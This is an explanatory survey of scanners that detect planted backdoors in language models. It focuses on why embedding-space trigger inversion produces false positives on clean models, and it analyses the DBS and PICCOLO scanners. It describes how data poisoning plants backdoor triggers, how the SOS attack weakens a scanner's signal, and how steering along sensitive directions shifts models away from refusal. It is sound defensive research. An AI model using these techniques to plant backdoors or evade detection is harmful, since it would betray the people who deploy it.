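# Telling planted backdoors from natural universal perturbations in embedding-space trigger inversion

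## Backdoors, trigger inversion and the problem of clean models

A planted backdoor is a hidden rule that someone has deliberately trained into a machine-learning model. When an input has a secret feature, called the trigger, the model produces an output that the attacker chose in advance, called the target. On all other inputs the model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the rule. Researchers also call a planted backdoor a "trojan" or an "injected backdoor".

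The first backdoor attacks targeted image classifiers. BadNets, which introduced them, showed that a simple visual mark could make a network mislabel a stop sign. Attacks on language models followed, and according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the traditional ones made a classifier err when rare tokens appeared in a text, while later ones make a generative model write a fixed sentence or a passage with a chosen sentiment. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report on a trojan-detection programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes language models that answer the user's question correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

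Backdoors are dangerous largely because of how models circulate. Many organisations download a model that a stranger has fine-tuned, or buy one from a vendor, and receive the weights without the training data. They want to know whether the model has a backdoor before they use it. A scanner is a program that tries to determine this from the model itself.

### How poisoned training plants a backdoor

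Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They insert the trigger into a few examples, change their labels to the target and return the examples to the training set.

In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Flan-T5-small, a small language model, while fine-tuning it to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They poisoned the negative reviews at a rate of 0.5%, attaching the phrase "Tell me seriously." to each chosen review and relabelling it as positive. Afterwards, the model classified every negative test review containing the phrase as positive, so the attack success rate (the share of inputs that a trigger moves to the target) was 100%. On reviews without the phrase, the model was right 90.9% of the time, against 92% for a copy trained on clean data. A buyer who measured only accuracy would have little reason to worry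 about that gap.

The phrase is deliberately unrelated to praise. An attacker could have used "magnificent", but that word looks odd in a hostile review, and a simple filter for unlikely wording might catch it.

In symbols, following Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, the attacker chooses a trigger $t^*$ and a target $y^*$ and trains the weights $\theta$ to minimize

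$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^*}\,\ell(f(x+t^*;\theta),y^*).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x+t^*$ is the text $x$ with the trigger inserted, $D$ is the clean data, $D^*$ holds the texts that the attacker altered, and $\ell$ is the usual loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the label in its second argument. The first term keeps the model accurate and the second plants the rule. Training minimizes both together over the same weights, so the finished model doesn't store the rule in a separate part that a defender could read.

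An attacker with access to the weights can also alter them directly, or can hide the backdoor in the architecture, as Reese and colleagues note, but poisoning the data is the most common method in the literature.

### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A scanner has to search over possible inputs to find an unknown trigger, which is awkward when the inputs are text. A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of BERT, a widely used model from 2018, has 30,522 tokens, and some recent models have around 150,000. The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. All later layers do arithmetic on these vectors.

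The natural tool for the search is gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change if each number in the input moved a little, shifts all the numbers in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This works well for images because a pixel can become slightly redder and the network is differentiable all the way back to the pixels. It cannot be applied directly to tokens, because a token's number is only a position in a list, with nothing between entries, and gradients cannot pass through the table lookup to reach it.

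Trying every combination is also infeasible. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token triggers, and even a short phrase like "Tell me seriously." has at least three tokens.

Every operation after the embedding lookup is differentiable, so a scanner can skip the lookup, insert its own vector where a token's embedding would go, and adjust that vector by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. This is called embedding-space inversion. The resulting vector may not match any token's embedding, because the embedding table holds only a few tens of thousands of points in a space of hundreds of dimensions or more, and nothing in the procedure makes the search end at one of them.

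### The inversion problem

Trigger inversion is the search for an input change that makes a model produce a suspected target on many inputs. The defender does not know the target and therefore tries each one in turn. For every possible label $y$, given clean inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that do not already belong to $y$, the scanner looks for

$$t_y=\arg\min_t\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i+t),\,y).$$

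In embedding space, $t$ is usually a short sequence of vectors that the scanner attaches to the embeddings of each $x_i$, though some methods add a vector to the existing embeddings. In either case, $t$ must be the same for all inputs. If the scanner could tailor $t$ to each review, it would produce ordinary adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), which would reveal little about a general rule.

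For the film-review classifier, the scanner would take a few dozen negative reviews, attach a random $t$ to all of them, and compute a loss that measures how far the model is from answering "positive". It would then adjust $t$ slightly to reduce this loss, and after some hundreds of such steps record the final loss and the attack success rate. Then it would repeat the whole procedure with positive reviews and the target "negative". *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes the loss and success rate as the signals such a method uses to predict whether the model has a backdoor.

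The scanner has full access to the model, so it can compute gradients, and a small set of clean examples of the task. It is not given the target, the poisoned data or any sample of the trigger. Researchers disagree about whether it may also use other models that are known to be clean. Several methods need such models to set their thresholds, but Li and colleagues object that a defender with a clean model for the same task could simply use that model.

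Shen and colleagues state two assumptions that let the search serve as a test for backdoors. The first is that, in a backdoored model, the search reaches a much lower loss for the true target label than for any other label. The second is that the lowest loss the search reaches on a backdoored model is much lower than the lowest it reaches on a clean one. If both hold, the scanner only has to find the label with the smallest loss and flag the model when that loss falls below a fixed threshold.

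Trigger inversion is attractive because it produces a candidate trigger that a defender can inspect, test and use for repair, whereas a scanner that looks only at statistics of the weights can only indicate that a model may contain a backdoor. Reese and colleagues say inversion was arguably the most successful approach in IARPA's competitions, especially in the later phases, when the models grew larger, although it requires far more computation.

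### Triggers without fixed words

The triggers so far have been phrases. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these static triggers, because the same words appear in every poisoned text. In one of its examples, the attacker inserts "Fermat", turning "I love the movie" into "I love the Fermat movie". A dynamic trigger is a more abstract feature, such as a style or sentence structure, so its wording changes from text to text. Dynamic triggers are also called semantic, though usage varies, and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* calls triggers that consist of particular tokens "syntactic".

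A backdoor trigger can be a sentence structure rather than a particular word. In an example from *CLIBE*, the trigger is a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause. The clean sentence "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The meaning hardly changes and no odd word appears. Another sentence with the same trigger begins with "If" and is about Smokey Robinson. The attacker produces such texts in bulk by running clean ones through a paraphrasing model. Style triggers work in the same way, and the experiments in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) rewrite prompts in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare. An attacker could also choose a topic as the trigger, which many different words can raise.

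A search for trigger words assumes that some fixed words, inserted into many texts, will move most of them to the target. With a dynamic trigger, there may be no such words. Zeng and colleagues tested two word-searching scanners, PICCOLO and DBS (Shen and colleagues' method), on backdoors with a syntactic trigger. Both could find words with a high success rate only for certain choices of clean samples. Zeng and colleagues calculate that a random choice gives a success rate of 0.8 less than 5% of the time. A defender cannot choose the right samples without already knowing the trigger.

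This pushes scanners towards continuous spaces. No word reproduces the effect of a subordinate clause, but some vector might, because the model has to turn any trigger into a change in its internal numbers that leads to the target. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a defence that starts from the idea that different ways of tampering with the text all cause a drift in a consistent direction in embedding space. If that is generally true, a scanner can look for the drift and ignore the form of the trigger. *CLIBE* moves further from the text and perturbs the model's weights.

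Some attackers already work in embedding space. In EmbedX, which the survey also covers, the attacker first optimizes a vector that activates the backdoor and then aligns the embeddings of several tokens with it. These tokens include rare words, misspellings and foreign equivalents, and any of them then serves as the trigger. A search for one particular word would find at most some of these triggers.

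### What a successful search leaves open

Shen and colleagues point out that the minimization above always produces one trigger per label, whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. A scanner therefore has to measure how well $t_y$ works, since its existence alone is not evidence of a backdoor. But $t_y$ often works well on clean models too, partly because training constrains a model's behaviour only near the vectors of real tokens and leaves it largely unconstrained elsewhere.

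The problem appears even when the search is limited to real words. Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed their poisoned and clean film-review classifiers towards a label. Their score is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the suspected target, so a lower score means a stronger push. On the clean model, "awful" scored 0.084 for the target "negative", and "loves" scored 0.306 for "positive". The word "awful" alone brought positive reviews, on average, close to an even split between the two labels, because the model had learned its meaning and not because anyone had planted it as a trigger.

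In the poisoned model, the same kind of word ranked first for each label, with "Effective" for "positive" (0.241) and "bland" for "negative" (0.064). The word "seriously", from the real trigger, ranked 830th for "positive", with a score of 0.798. A scanner that picked the label with the strongest token would have wrongly named "negative" as the target. Comparing the two labels would not have helped either, because the gap between their best scores was larger in the clean model (0.222) than in the poisoned one (0.177). These results come from one small model and one trigger, and single tokens are a crude test of a three-word phrase, but Li and colleagues report much the same for triggers of several tokens. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) concludes that a search must exclude words with a strong natural association with the target. For most tasks, no complete list of such words exists, and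 a list that is too broad would also exclude "seriously".

Zeng and colleagues reported a more severe case of the problem in clean toxic-comment classifiers, where PICCOLO tended to find universal perturbations, fixed changes that push many inputs to the same label, with high success rates. They compared 40 clean BERT models with 40 BERT models that had a syntactic backdoor, scoring each model by the success rate of its inverted words. The ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores above a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.163. Chance would give 0.5, so the clean models usually scored as more suspicious than the backdoored ones. Part of this result comes from the backdoored models, which had no fixed trigger words for PICCOLO to find. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that inversion works much better on a backdoored model than on a clean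 one.

Searching over embeddings makes it possible to imitate a style or a construction, but it loses the one built-in check of a word-level search, that a person could type the result. The search can therefore find more false triggers as well as more real ones. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout IARPA's programme. They explain that behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because a small fixed change that causes strong misclassification could be a trojan or an adversarial example that the search discovered in a model nobody had poisoned.

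The distinction between planted backdoors and natural weaknesses matters even though an attacker can sometimes exploit both. A scanner that flags every model is useless to a buyer. Removing a supposed backdoor also usually lowers the model's accuracy, and if the model was clean, the owner loses that accuracy for no benefit. Finding a planted backdoor also means that someone tampered with the model, which is a reason to check the supplier's other models.

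A scanner therefore needs a second test after the search. Researchers have tried checking whether the vector lies close to real words, how large a change it makes, whether it moves the model's internal state in an unusual direction, how it compares with what the same search finds in clean reference models, and whether the candidate trigger holds up when verified.

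## Why a clean model yields a vector that forces the target

Embedding-space inversion succeeds on clean models for three reasons. Training doesn't constrain a model's behaviour on nearly all the vectors that the search can reach. A classifier also has directions that push many different inputs towards the same label. Finally, the search adjusts thousands of numbers to fit a few dozen sentences, so it can succeed on those sentences by coincidence. A defender can rule out coincidence by testing the vector on new sentences. Vectors that work for either of the first two reasons can still pass this test, so many methods also limit the vector's norm, or length.

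### Vectors that match no token

Shen and colleagues attribute many false results of inversion to vectors that match no valid token. They call the model's behaviour on these vectors "largely undefined". The network still computes an output for every vector, but training never penalised wrong outputs on these. A search that rewards the label "positive" will settle on vectors where that label happens to score highly.

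One such place is a weighted average of the whole vocabulary in which every token has a small share. No sentence contains such a blend, yet it can reach a very small loss, which is why DBS gradually narrows the blend to a single token. Backdoored models have this weakness too. Shen and colleagues found that in a model with a planted trigger, a large region around the trigger's embedding gave a loss about as small as the trigger itself. A search can therefore end at a meaningless vector in either kind of model, so finding one doesn't show that the model is clean.

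Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a single unconstrained vector can make a clean model predict. They placed a vector in front of a text and optimized the vector, as an inversion would, until Llama-3.1-8B predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens correctly. This worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, and for up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, where knowledge of English is little help. On random words, the optimized vector removed about 4,500 bits of uncertainty, whereas a real token can convey at most about 17 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 128,256.

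The experiment did not test universality, because it fitted a separate vector to each text and gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. But a scanner's target is usually one label or a short sentence, much shorter than a thousand tokens.

Some scanners add their vector at a later layer, to the hidden state, which is the vector the model holds for each token between two layers. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no real prompt produces the shifted hidden state. A model with a limited context length accepts only finitely many prompts, so the hidden states that text can produce are isolated points, and adding a vector to one of them gives exactly another only by coincidence. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next. The theorem covers only exact equality,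 so a shifted state could count as unreachable even if it were so close to a real one that the model would treat the two almost identically. But Mishra and colleagues also warn that success with an added vector is not evidence that any text would do the same, and this applies to scanning.

### Directions that many inputs share

Undefined behaviour explains why a strange vector can have a strong effect, but not why the same vector works on hundreds of different inputs. The best-known explanation for that comes from research on image classifiers.

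Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern that would change a network's label when added to almost any photograph. Treating each image's pixel values as a single vector, they limited the pattern's length to 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. On six networks, the pattern changed the labels of 82% to 90% of 50,000 images not used in the search. Random patterns of the same length, tested on one of the networks, changed only 10%.

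Their explanation is geometric. Near each image there is a boundary where the network's label changes, and the shortest way across is perpendicular to it. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a universal pattern would have to be about as long as a random pattern with the same effect, which they put at roughly 20,000. To see why a length of 2,000 was enough, they computed the shortest label-changing step for many images and found that most of these steps lay close to a small set of common directions. A random pattern built from the 100 strongest of those directions changed the labels of 38% of new images. Shared directions therefore account for much of the effect, and searching for the best combination of them accounts for the rest.

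Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their patterns sent most images to a few "dominant labels", even though they did not target any particular label. They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of image space. A scanner that looks for one label that is much easier to reach than the others may therefore flag a clean model, since a clean model can have such a label too.

Text classifiers behave similarly. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, Gao and Oates (2019) added the same vector to every token embedding in a clean BERT's input. A vector of length 0.2 cut accuracy on film reviews from 92.9% to 58.5%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 93.1%. The vector was small enough that tokens kept on average about 84% of their five nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. Gao and Oates tried only to cause errors, not to force a target label.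 But on a two-label task about whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell to 49.9%, roughly what a classifier would score by giving every input the same label.

Real words can exploit the same weakness. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short word sequences that would flip a clean classifier's predictions, excluding words that express sentiment. The sequence "zoning tapping fiennes" cut one model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In a task where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, the single word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues connect these triggers to known biases in the training data. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) also name biased datasets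 as a cause of the triggers they found in clean models of program code, and report that the training procedure made little difference.

The closest recent measurements on chat models come from work on steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the shifts derived from individual training examples with their average. It finds that steering succeeds more reliably when the individual shifts point the same way, a condition close to the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for images.

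In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions to which three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters are most sensitive. Their loss measures how improbable a chosen word is at the start of the reply, so it closely resembles an inversion loss. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the most sensitive directions shifted the first token's probabilities away from refusal on 100% of the held-out harmful requests, though this is far from forcing an output. On some other tasks, the sensitive directions reversed the intended behaviour on little more than half of the inputs. A direction can therefore have a large effect on each input without having the same effect on all of them, and only directions with a consistent effect produce universal perturbations.

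### More free numbers than sentences

A scanner that attaches ten 768-dimensional vectors to BERT has 7,680 numbers to adjust and may have only 20 clean sentences to fit. With that many adjustable numbers, the search can flip all 20 to the target label even if the sentences have no direction in common.

Suppose that the model responds linearly and that each sentence has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Moving one unit along a sentence's direction raises the target's score by 3 logits (a logit is a label's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities). If each sentence reaches the decision boundary after a 6-logit increase, the search can move 2 units along each of the 20 directions. The combined vector has length $2\sqrt{20}\approx 8.9$ and brings every sentence to the boundary, and a slightly longer one flips them all. The vector has no effect on a twenty-first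 sentence whose direction is at right angles to the other 20, so the attack success rate falls from 100% on the original sentences to zero on new ones like this.

Real sentences overlap much more than this, so the fall is usually smaller, but extra vectors still add a lot of room for memorising. Kuratov and colleagues found that one vector could make Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 512 tokens, and 16 vectors could make it reproduce 7,168.

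Testing the vector on held-out sentences shows whether it relies on accidents of the original 20, since such a vector will fail on new sentences. One that relies on the model itself will still work, because the new sentences pass through the same weights, with the same undefined regions and shared directions. In the image experiments, the pattern for the network CaffeNet changed the labels of 85.4% of the images used to compute it and 85.6% of the held-out images. For the other five networks, the two figures differed by less than three percentage points. Wallace and colleagues also measured their triggers on separate test data.

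Twenty held-out sentences are few, even for ruling out coincidence. If a vector flips all 20, its true success rate could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level.

### A linear example with a norm bound

Norm bounds depend on a planted backdoor producing a stronger response than anything a model learns by accident. There is some reason to expect this. Poisoned training keeps strengthening the response until a short trigger outweighs all the other words in a text, whereas no one tries to strengthen a natural direction.

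The following numbers are illustrative. Call the correct label's logit minus the target's logit the margin, and suppose that margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A vector of length $L$, along a direction that gives $g$ logits per unit of length, subtracts $gL$ from every margin. It flips each input whose margin is smaller than that, so the share of flipped inputs is

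$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{gL-6}{1.5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the clean model, the best shared direction gives 3 logits per unit. In the backdoored model, the planted direction gives 9.

| Norm bound | Inputs flipped in the clean model | Inputs flipped in the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 98% | over 99.9% |

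At a bound of 0.5, a scanner misses most of the planted effect. At 1, it can easily tell the models apart. At 3, it finds a nearly perfect vector in both, and testing on held-out sentences doesn't help because the clean model's vector works equally well on them. The useful range is narrow even though the planted direction is three times as strong as the clean model's, and the person running the scanner can't know the two strengths in advance.

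The response to a planted trigger may also be weaker than the response to a natural one. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a clean image classifier whose natural trigger is a smaller patch than a planted one. No size threshold that flags smaller triggers as planted could classify both correctly.

### Why the number of positions matters

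The table assumes that the scanner attaches a single vector. Suppose instead that it attaches $m$ vectors at different positions, with lengths $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_m$, and that each position gives the same $g$ logits per unit. The pushes add up, while the total length follows Pythagoras:

$$\text{push}=g\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell_j,\qquad L=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell_j^2}.$$

For a fixed total length $L$, the push is greatest when all $m$ vectors are equally long. Each then has length $L/\sqrt m$, and the push is $g\sqrt m\,L$. The total length needed for a given push therefore falls as $1/\sqrt m$. Flipping 98% of inputs in the clean model took a length of 3 with one position, but takes a total length of only 1 with nine. With ten positions, a total length of 1 flips about 99% of inputs, compared with 2% for one position. A bound of 1 therefore can't be interpreted unless the scanner's designer also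 states the number of positions.

If extra positions help the planted backdoor as much as they help the clean model, dividing the bound by $\sqrt m$ restores the original separation. But they may not help the backdoor at all. A model trained to respond to one phrase in one place need not respond ten times as strongly to ten copies. If they don't help, the backdoored model still needs a length of 1 with ten positions, while the clean one needs only 0.95, so no bound on total length can separate them. Using fewer positions would then be better than tightening the bound.

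Some researchers limit the perturbation at each position separately. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), which trains models to resist embedding attacks, limits the length of the perturbation to each token embedding. The available push then grows in proportion to $m$. With a limit of 1 per position, three positions are enough to flip 98% of the clean model's inputs in the example. Gao and Oates also set their limit per token, so adding a vector of length 0.2 to every token of a 25-token review gives a perturbation with a total length of 1.

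In real models, positions are rarely equally effective. Wallace and colleagues reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46% with one trigger word and to 13% with ten. If the margins followed a bell curve, as in the example, the ten words together shifted them less than twice as far as the one word did. This is weak evidence about what ten free vectors could do, because words offer far fewer options than free vectors and a longer sequence is harder to optimize. Still, the $1/\sqrt m$ rule is best read as what a search achieves when extra positions don't interfere with each other.

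### Setting the bound

Distances between real token embeddings provide one scale for bounding the vector that a scanner adds to existing embeddings. A bound well below the usual distance between neighbouring tokens ensures that the scanner isn't simply swapping one word for another. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured these distances for all 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. The median distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.106, and the closest pair was 0.030 apart, where distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. BERT-tiny's embeddings have 128 coordinates, so two tokens 0.106 apart by this measure can be anywhere from 0.106 to 1.2 apart in Euclidean distance. A defender who takes the figure from one measure and applies it in the other could set the bound wrong by a factor of eleven.

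The problem is harder when a scanner inserts a new vector. The planted trigger word's embedding has ordinary length, so the bound on length must be large enough to include it. That bound also allows a vast number of vectors that match no token, some of which may force the target on clean models. Distance from the nearest real token is therefore more informative than length for inserted vectors.

Work on adversarial training, which aims to make models robust, suggests some typical perturbation limits. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) limits the perturbation of each token in GPT-2 Small to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. Over 100 tokens, the upper value allows a total length equal to one average embedding. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026)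 tried absolute limits from 0 to 0.1 on Vicuna-7B and found that, under standard adversarial training, the model's ordinary answers quickly got worse as the limit grew. Neither experiment tested whether a given limit separates planted backdoors from natural perturbations.

In most current language models, each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the state tends to get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates that if the layers contribute independent vectors of length 1, the state's length after $L$ layers is about $\sqrt L$. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the growth can be roughly proportional to the number of layers when the contributions point the same way, as they may early in training.

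The next layer usually rescales the hidden state before using it, so, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the layer's computation depends far more on the state's direction than on its length. The effect of an added vector therefore depends mainly on how far it turns the state. After 36 layers, the square-root estimate gives a state of length 6, which a vector of length 1 at right angles turns by about 9 degrees. If the state has grown to length 36, the same vector turns it by less than 2 degrees. A bound on the vector's length at a later layer should therefore be a fraction of the hidden state's length.

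Absolute bounds also transfer badly between designs. *LayerRoPE* (2026) introduces a different way for layers to scale what they read and write. In one design with 1.3 billion parameters, this scaling raised the variance of the final hidden states 94-fold, making them nearly ten times as long.

Relative bounds also have problems. A few coordinates of a hidden state can become very large with little effect on the next layer's computation, and they inflate the length against which the scanner measures its vector. The size of a normal change also depends on depth. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the layers' contributions, relative to the hidden state, drop sharply near the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers. A perturbation of 10% might therefore be similar in size to what an early layer adds but much larger than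 what most layers in the second half add.

A vector's length is only a rough guide to its effect, even when the length is well scaled. Azizi and colleagues measured the curvature of their loss along different directions of the hidden state, and the largest curvature they estimated was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest, depending on the model, task and layer. The change in loss due to curvature grows with the square of the vector's length, so a vector along the least curved direction would have to be about 7 to 61 times as long as one along the most curved direction to produce the same change. A search that settles in a poor direction will therefore return a much longer vector than necessary, and under a tight bound on length it may find nothing even in a model that has a backdoor.

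## DBS and PICCOLO: from vectors back to real words

A limit on length cannot exclude vectors that match no token, so some scanners require the search to end at real words. In 2022, overlapping teams led from Purdue University published two such scanners, DBS (dynamic bound-scaling) by Shen and colleagues and *PICCOLO* by Liu, Shen and colleagues. Both start with blends of words, which gradient descent can optimize, and then try to turn the blend into words a person could type.

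### Blends of tokens

DBS never adjusts an embedding directly. For each position $i$ in the trigger, it gives every token $c_j$ in the vocabulary a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and inserts the weighted average of their embeddings,

$$v_i=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_{ij}\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_{ij}=1,$$

where $p$ is the size of the vocabulary and $e(c_j)$ is the embedding of token $c_j$. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the embeddings. With only three tokens, it would be a triangle with a token at each corner. A real token is the case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, which is known as a one-hot weighting.

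The hull bounds the norm, since an average of embeddings can't be longer than the longest of them. It still contains many false results, because almost every point in it is a blend that no text can produce, and training doesn't define the model's behaviour at those points any more than it does outside the hull.

Rounding the blend to a word at the end doesn't reliably fix this, because BERT's 30,522 weights determine only 768 coordinates. Many different blends therefore give exactly the same vector, and the heaviest token in one may be light in another. Choosing the word closest to the vector doesn't work well either. Liu and colleagues searched over bare embeddings in a model whose planted trigger was "immensity" and found a vector that flipped all 20 sample sentences. The closest word was "lankan", which flipped 25% of them. A scanner that rounded the vector before testing it would have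 classified this model as clean.

### Cooling and rollback

DBS makes the search itself converge on single tokens. It computes the weights from unrestricted scores $w_{ij}$ with a softmax function,

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_{k=1}^{p}\exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)},$$

and gradually lowers the temperature $\lambda$. Suppose that one of BERT's tokens has a score of 5 and all the others have 0. At a temperature of 1, that token gets 0.5% of the weight. At 0.5 it gets 42%, and at 0.25 it gets 99.99%. Two halvings turn an almost uniform blend into what is nearly a single word, although the scores have not changed.

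The search starts at a high temperature, where the loss is smooth and is low across a large region around the planted trigger. Shen and colleagues observe that this region shrinks as the temperature falls but always contains the trigger, because a one-hot weighting gives the same vector, and therefore the same loss, at every temperature. The search can follow the region down to the trigger. Starting at a low temperature would be simpler, but the loss then changes abruptly from place to place, and the search gets stuck on real words that have little effect.

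DBS sometimes follows the wrong region. It can detect this from the loss, which must be very small for a planted trigger because the attacker trained the model to make it so. Most optimization problems offer no such check, since a poor solution may be the best available. DBS checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is below a set bound, DBS halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, adds random noise to the scores and resumes the search from there. It accepts a result only when every position has settled on one token and the loss is still below the bound. The published version searches for ten tokens at once, using 20 sentences per class and 200 rounds of optimization.

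A clean model has no planted trigger, so ideally the search keeps raising and lowering the temperature until it runs out of rounds. But if some ordinary words happen to have a low loss, the search will settle on them.

### What the loss threshold assumes

DBS repeats the search for every candidate label and keeps the label with the smallest loss. It flags the model if

$$\min_y \mathcal{L}(t_y,y)<\beta,$$

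where $\mathcal{L}(t_y,y)$ is the loss of the best trigger found for label $y$ and $\beta$ is a fixed threshold.

One of the two assumptions described earlier is that the true target has a far lower loss than other labels. This helps DBS name the right target in a backdoored model, but it doesn't apply to a clean model, where one label will always have the smallest loss. Whether a clean model passes depends entirely on the other assumption, that inversion reaches a far lower loss on a backdoored model than on a clean one.

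That assumption also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of labels grows, because one unlucky search is enough to flag a clean model. Suppose a model marks six kinds of name in a text, such as people and places, and a backdoor might turn any kind into any other. There are 30 combinations of original label and target. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false low loss, 26% of clean models would be wrongly flagged, compared with 2% for a film-review classifier with two combinations. DBS saves time by running a short search on every combination and a full one only on the two with the lowest losses, but the problem remains because this selection favors combinations with false low losses.

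The gap in loss between clean and backdoored models also depends on where the search is allowed to stop. Shen and colleagues compared the loss curves of one clean and one backdoored sentiment model. When the search could stop anywhere in the hull, it reached extremely small losses on both. The gap appeared only when cooling forced the search onto real tokens, where the loss was low for the backdoored model and much higher for the clean one. The assumption therefore depends on the search as well as the backdoor, and a better search that found strong natural triggers more often would weaken it.

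For sentiment models, restricting the search to real tokens wasn't enough. To avoid false positives, Shen and colleagues also used a second, clean sentiment model during the search to ensure that the inverted words were neutral. Without such a check, a word like "awful" could pass for a planted trigger. The second model should remove words whose effect comes from their ordinary meaning or from biases shared by both models' training data, but it can't be relied on to remove a weakness peculiar to the model under test. Using a second model also goes beyond the paper's threat model, in which the defender has only the suspect model and a handful of clean examples.

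Setting the threshold $\beta$ also requires models known to be clean or backdoored. For each task, Shen and colleagues used a quarter of the training models.

### DBS's errors on clean models

Shen and colleagues tested DBS on models from rounds 6 to 8 of TrojAI, IARPA's trojan-detection competition. Their introduction gives the number of models as 1,584, but the counts for the separate rounds add up to 1,548. The models classified sentiment, marked names or answered questions about a passage. DBS correctly identified whether a model had a trojan in 90.5% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the task and on whether the models came from the training or test set.

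Accuracy doesn't show how many clean models a scanner wrongly flags. The lowest accuracy, 90.5% on 360 question-answering models, means about 34 mistakes. If half of those models were clean, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 19%.

In a smaller but more informative experiment, Shen and colleagues removed parts of DBS and ran it on 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each of the three tasks. The following counts are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

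| Version of DBS | Clean models flagged, of 60 | Backdoored models missed, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Without cooling | 42 | 5 |
| Cooling without rollback | 1 | 15 |
| Full version | 1 | 6 |

Nearly all of DBS's protection against false positives comes from cooling. Without it, DBS flagged 70% of the clean models. Rollback reduced missed backdoors from 15 to 6. It also gives the search extra attempts on clean models, but these produced no additional false positives.

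One error in 60 is encouraging, but it is compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 8% at the 95% confidence level. The clean models also came from the same competition rounds as the models used to set the threshold. A company scanning a model from elsewhere would not have a matched set of models for setting its threshold.

Results on the other 120 models in the evaluation show how much the choice of threshold can matter. These models cover three attacks, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each, although two of the attacks share the same clean models. Hidden Killer uses sentence structure as its trigger, and Combination Lock replaces words with synonyms. With $\beta=0.3$, DBS was 95% accurate on Hidden Killer and 100% accurate on Combination Lock. In the third attack, SOS, the attacker adds correctly labeled training texts that contain only part of the trigger phrase, so that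 the model learns to respond only to the complete phrase. This shrinks the region of low loss that DBS relies on. Shen and colleagues report 87.5% accuracy on SOS, but with $\beta=1$.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target, so a threshold of 0.3 on the average loss corresponds to a typical probability of 74%, and a threshold of 1 to only 37%. The SOS models have two labels, so they still classify a review with a 37% probability of being positive as negative. A threshold of 1 can therefore flag a model whose inverted words don't flip a typical review. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose a different threshold for each attack.

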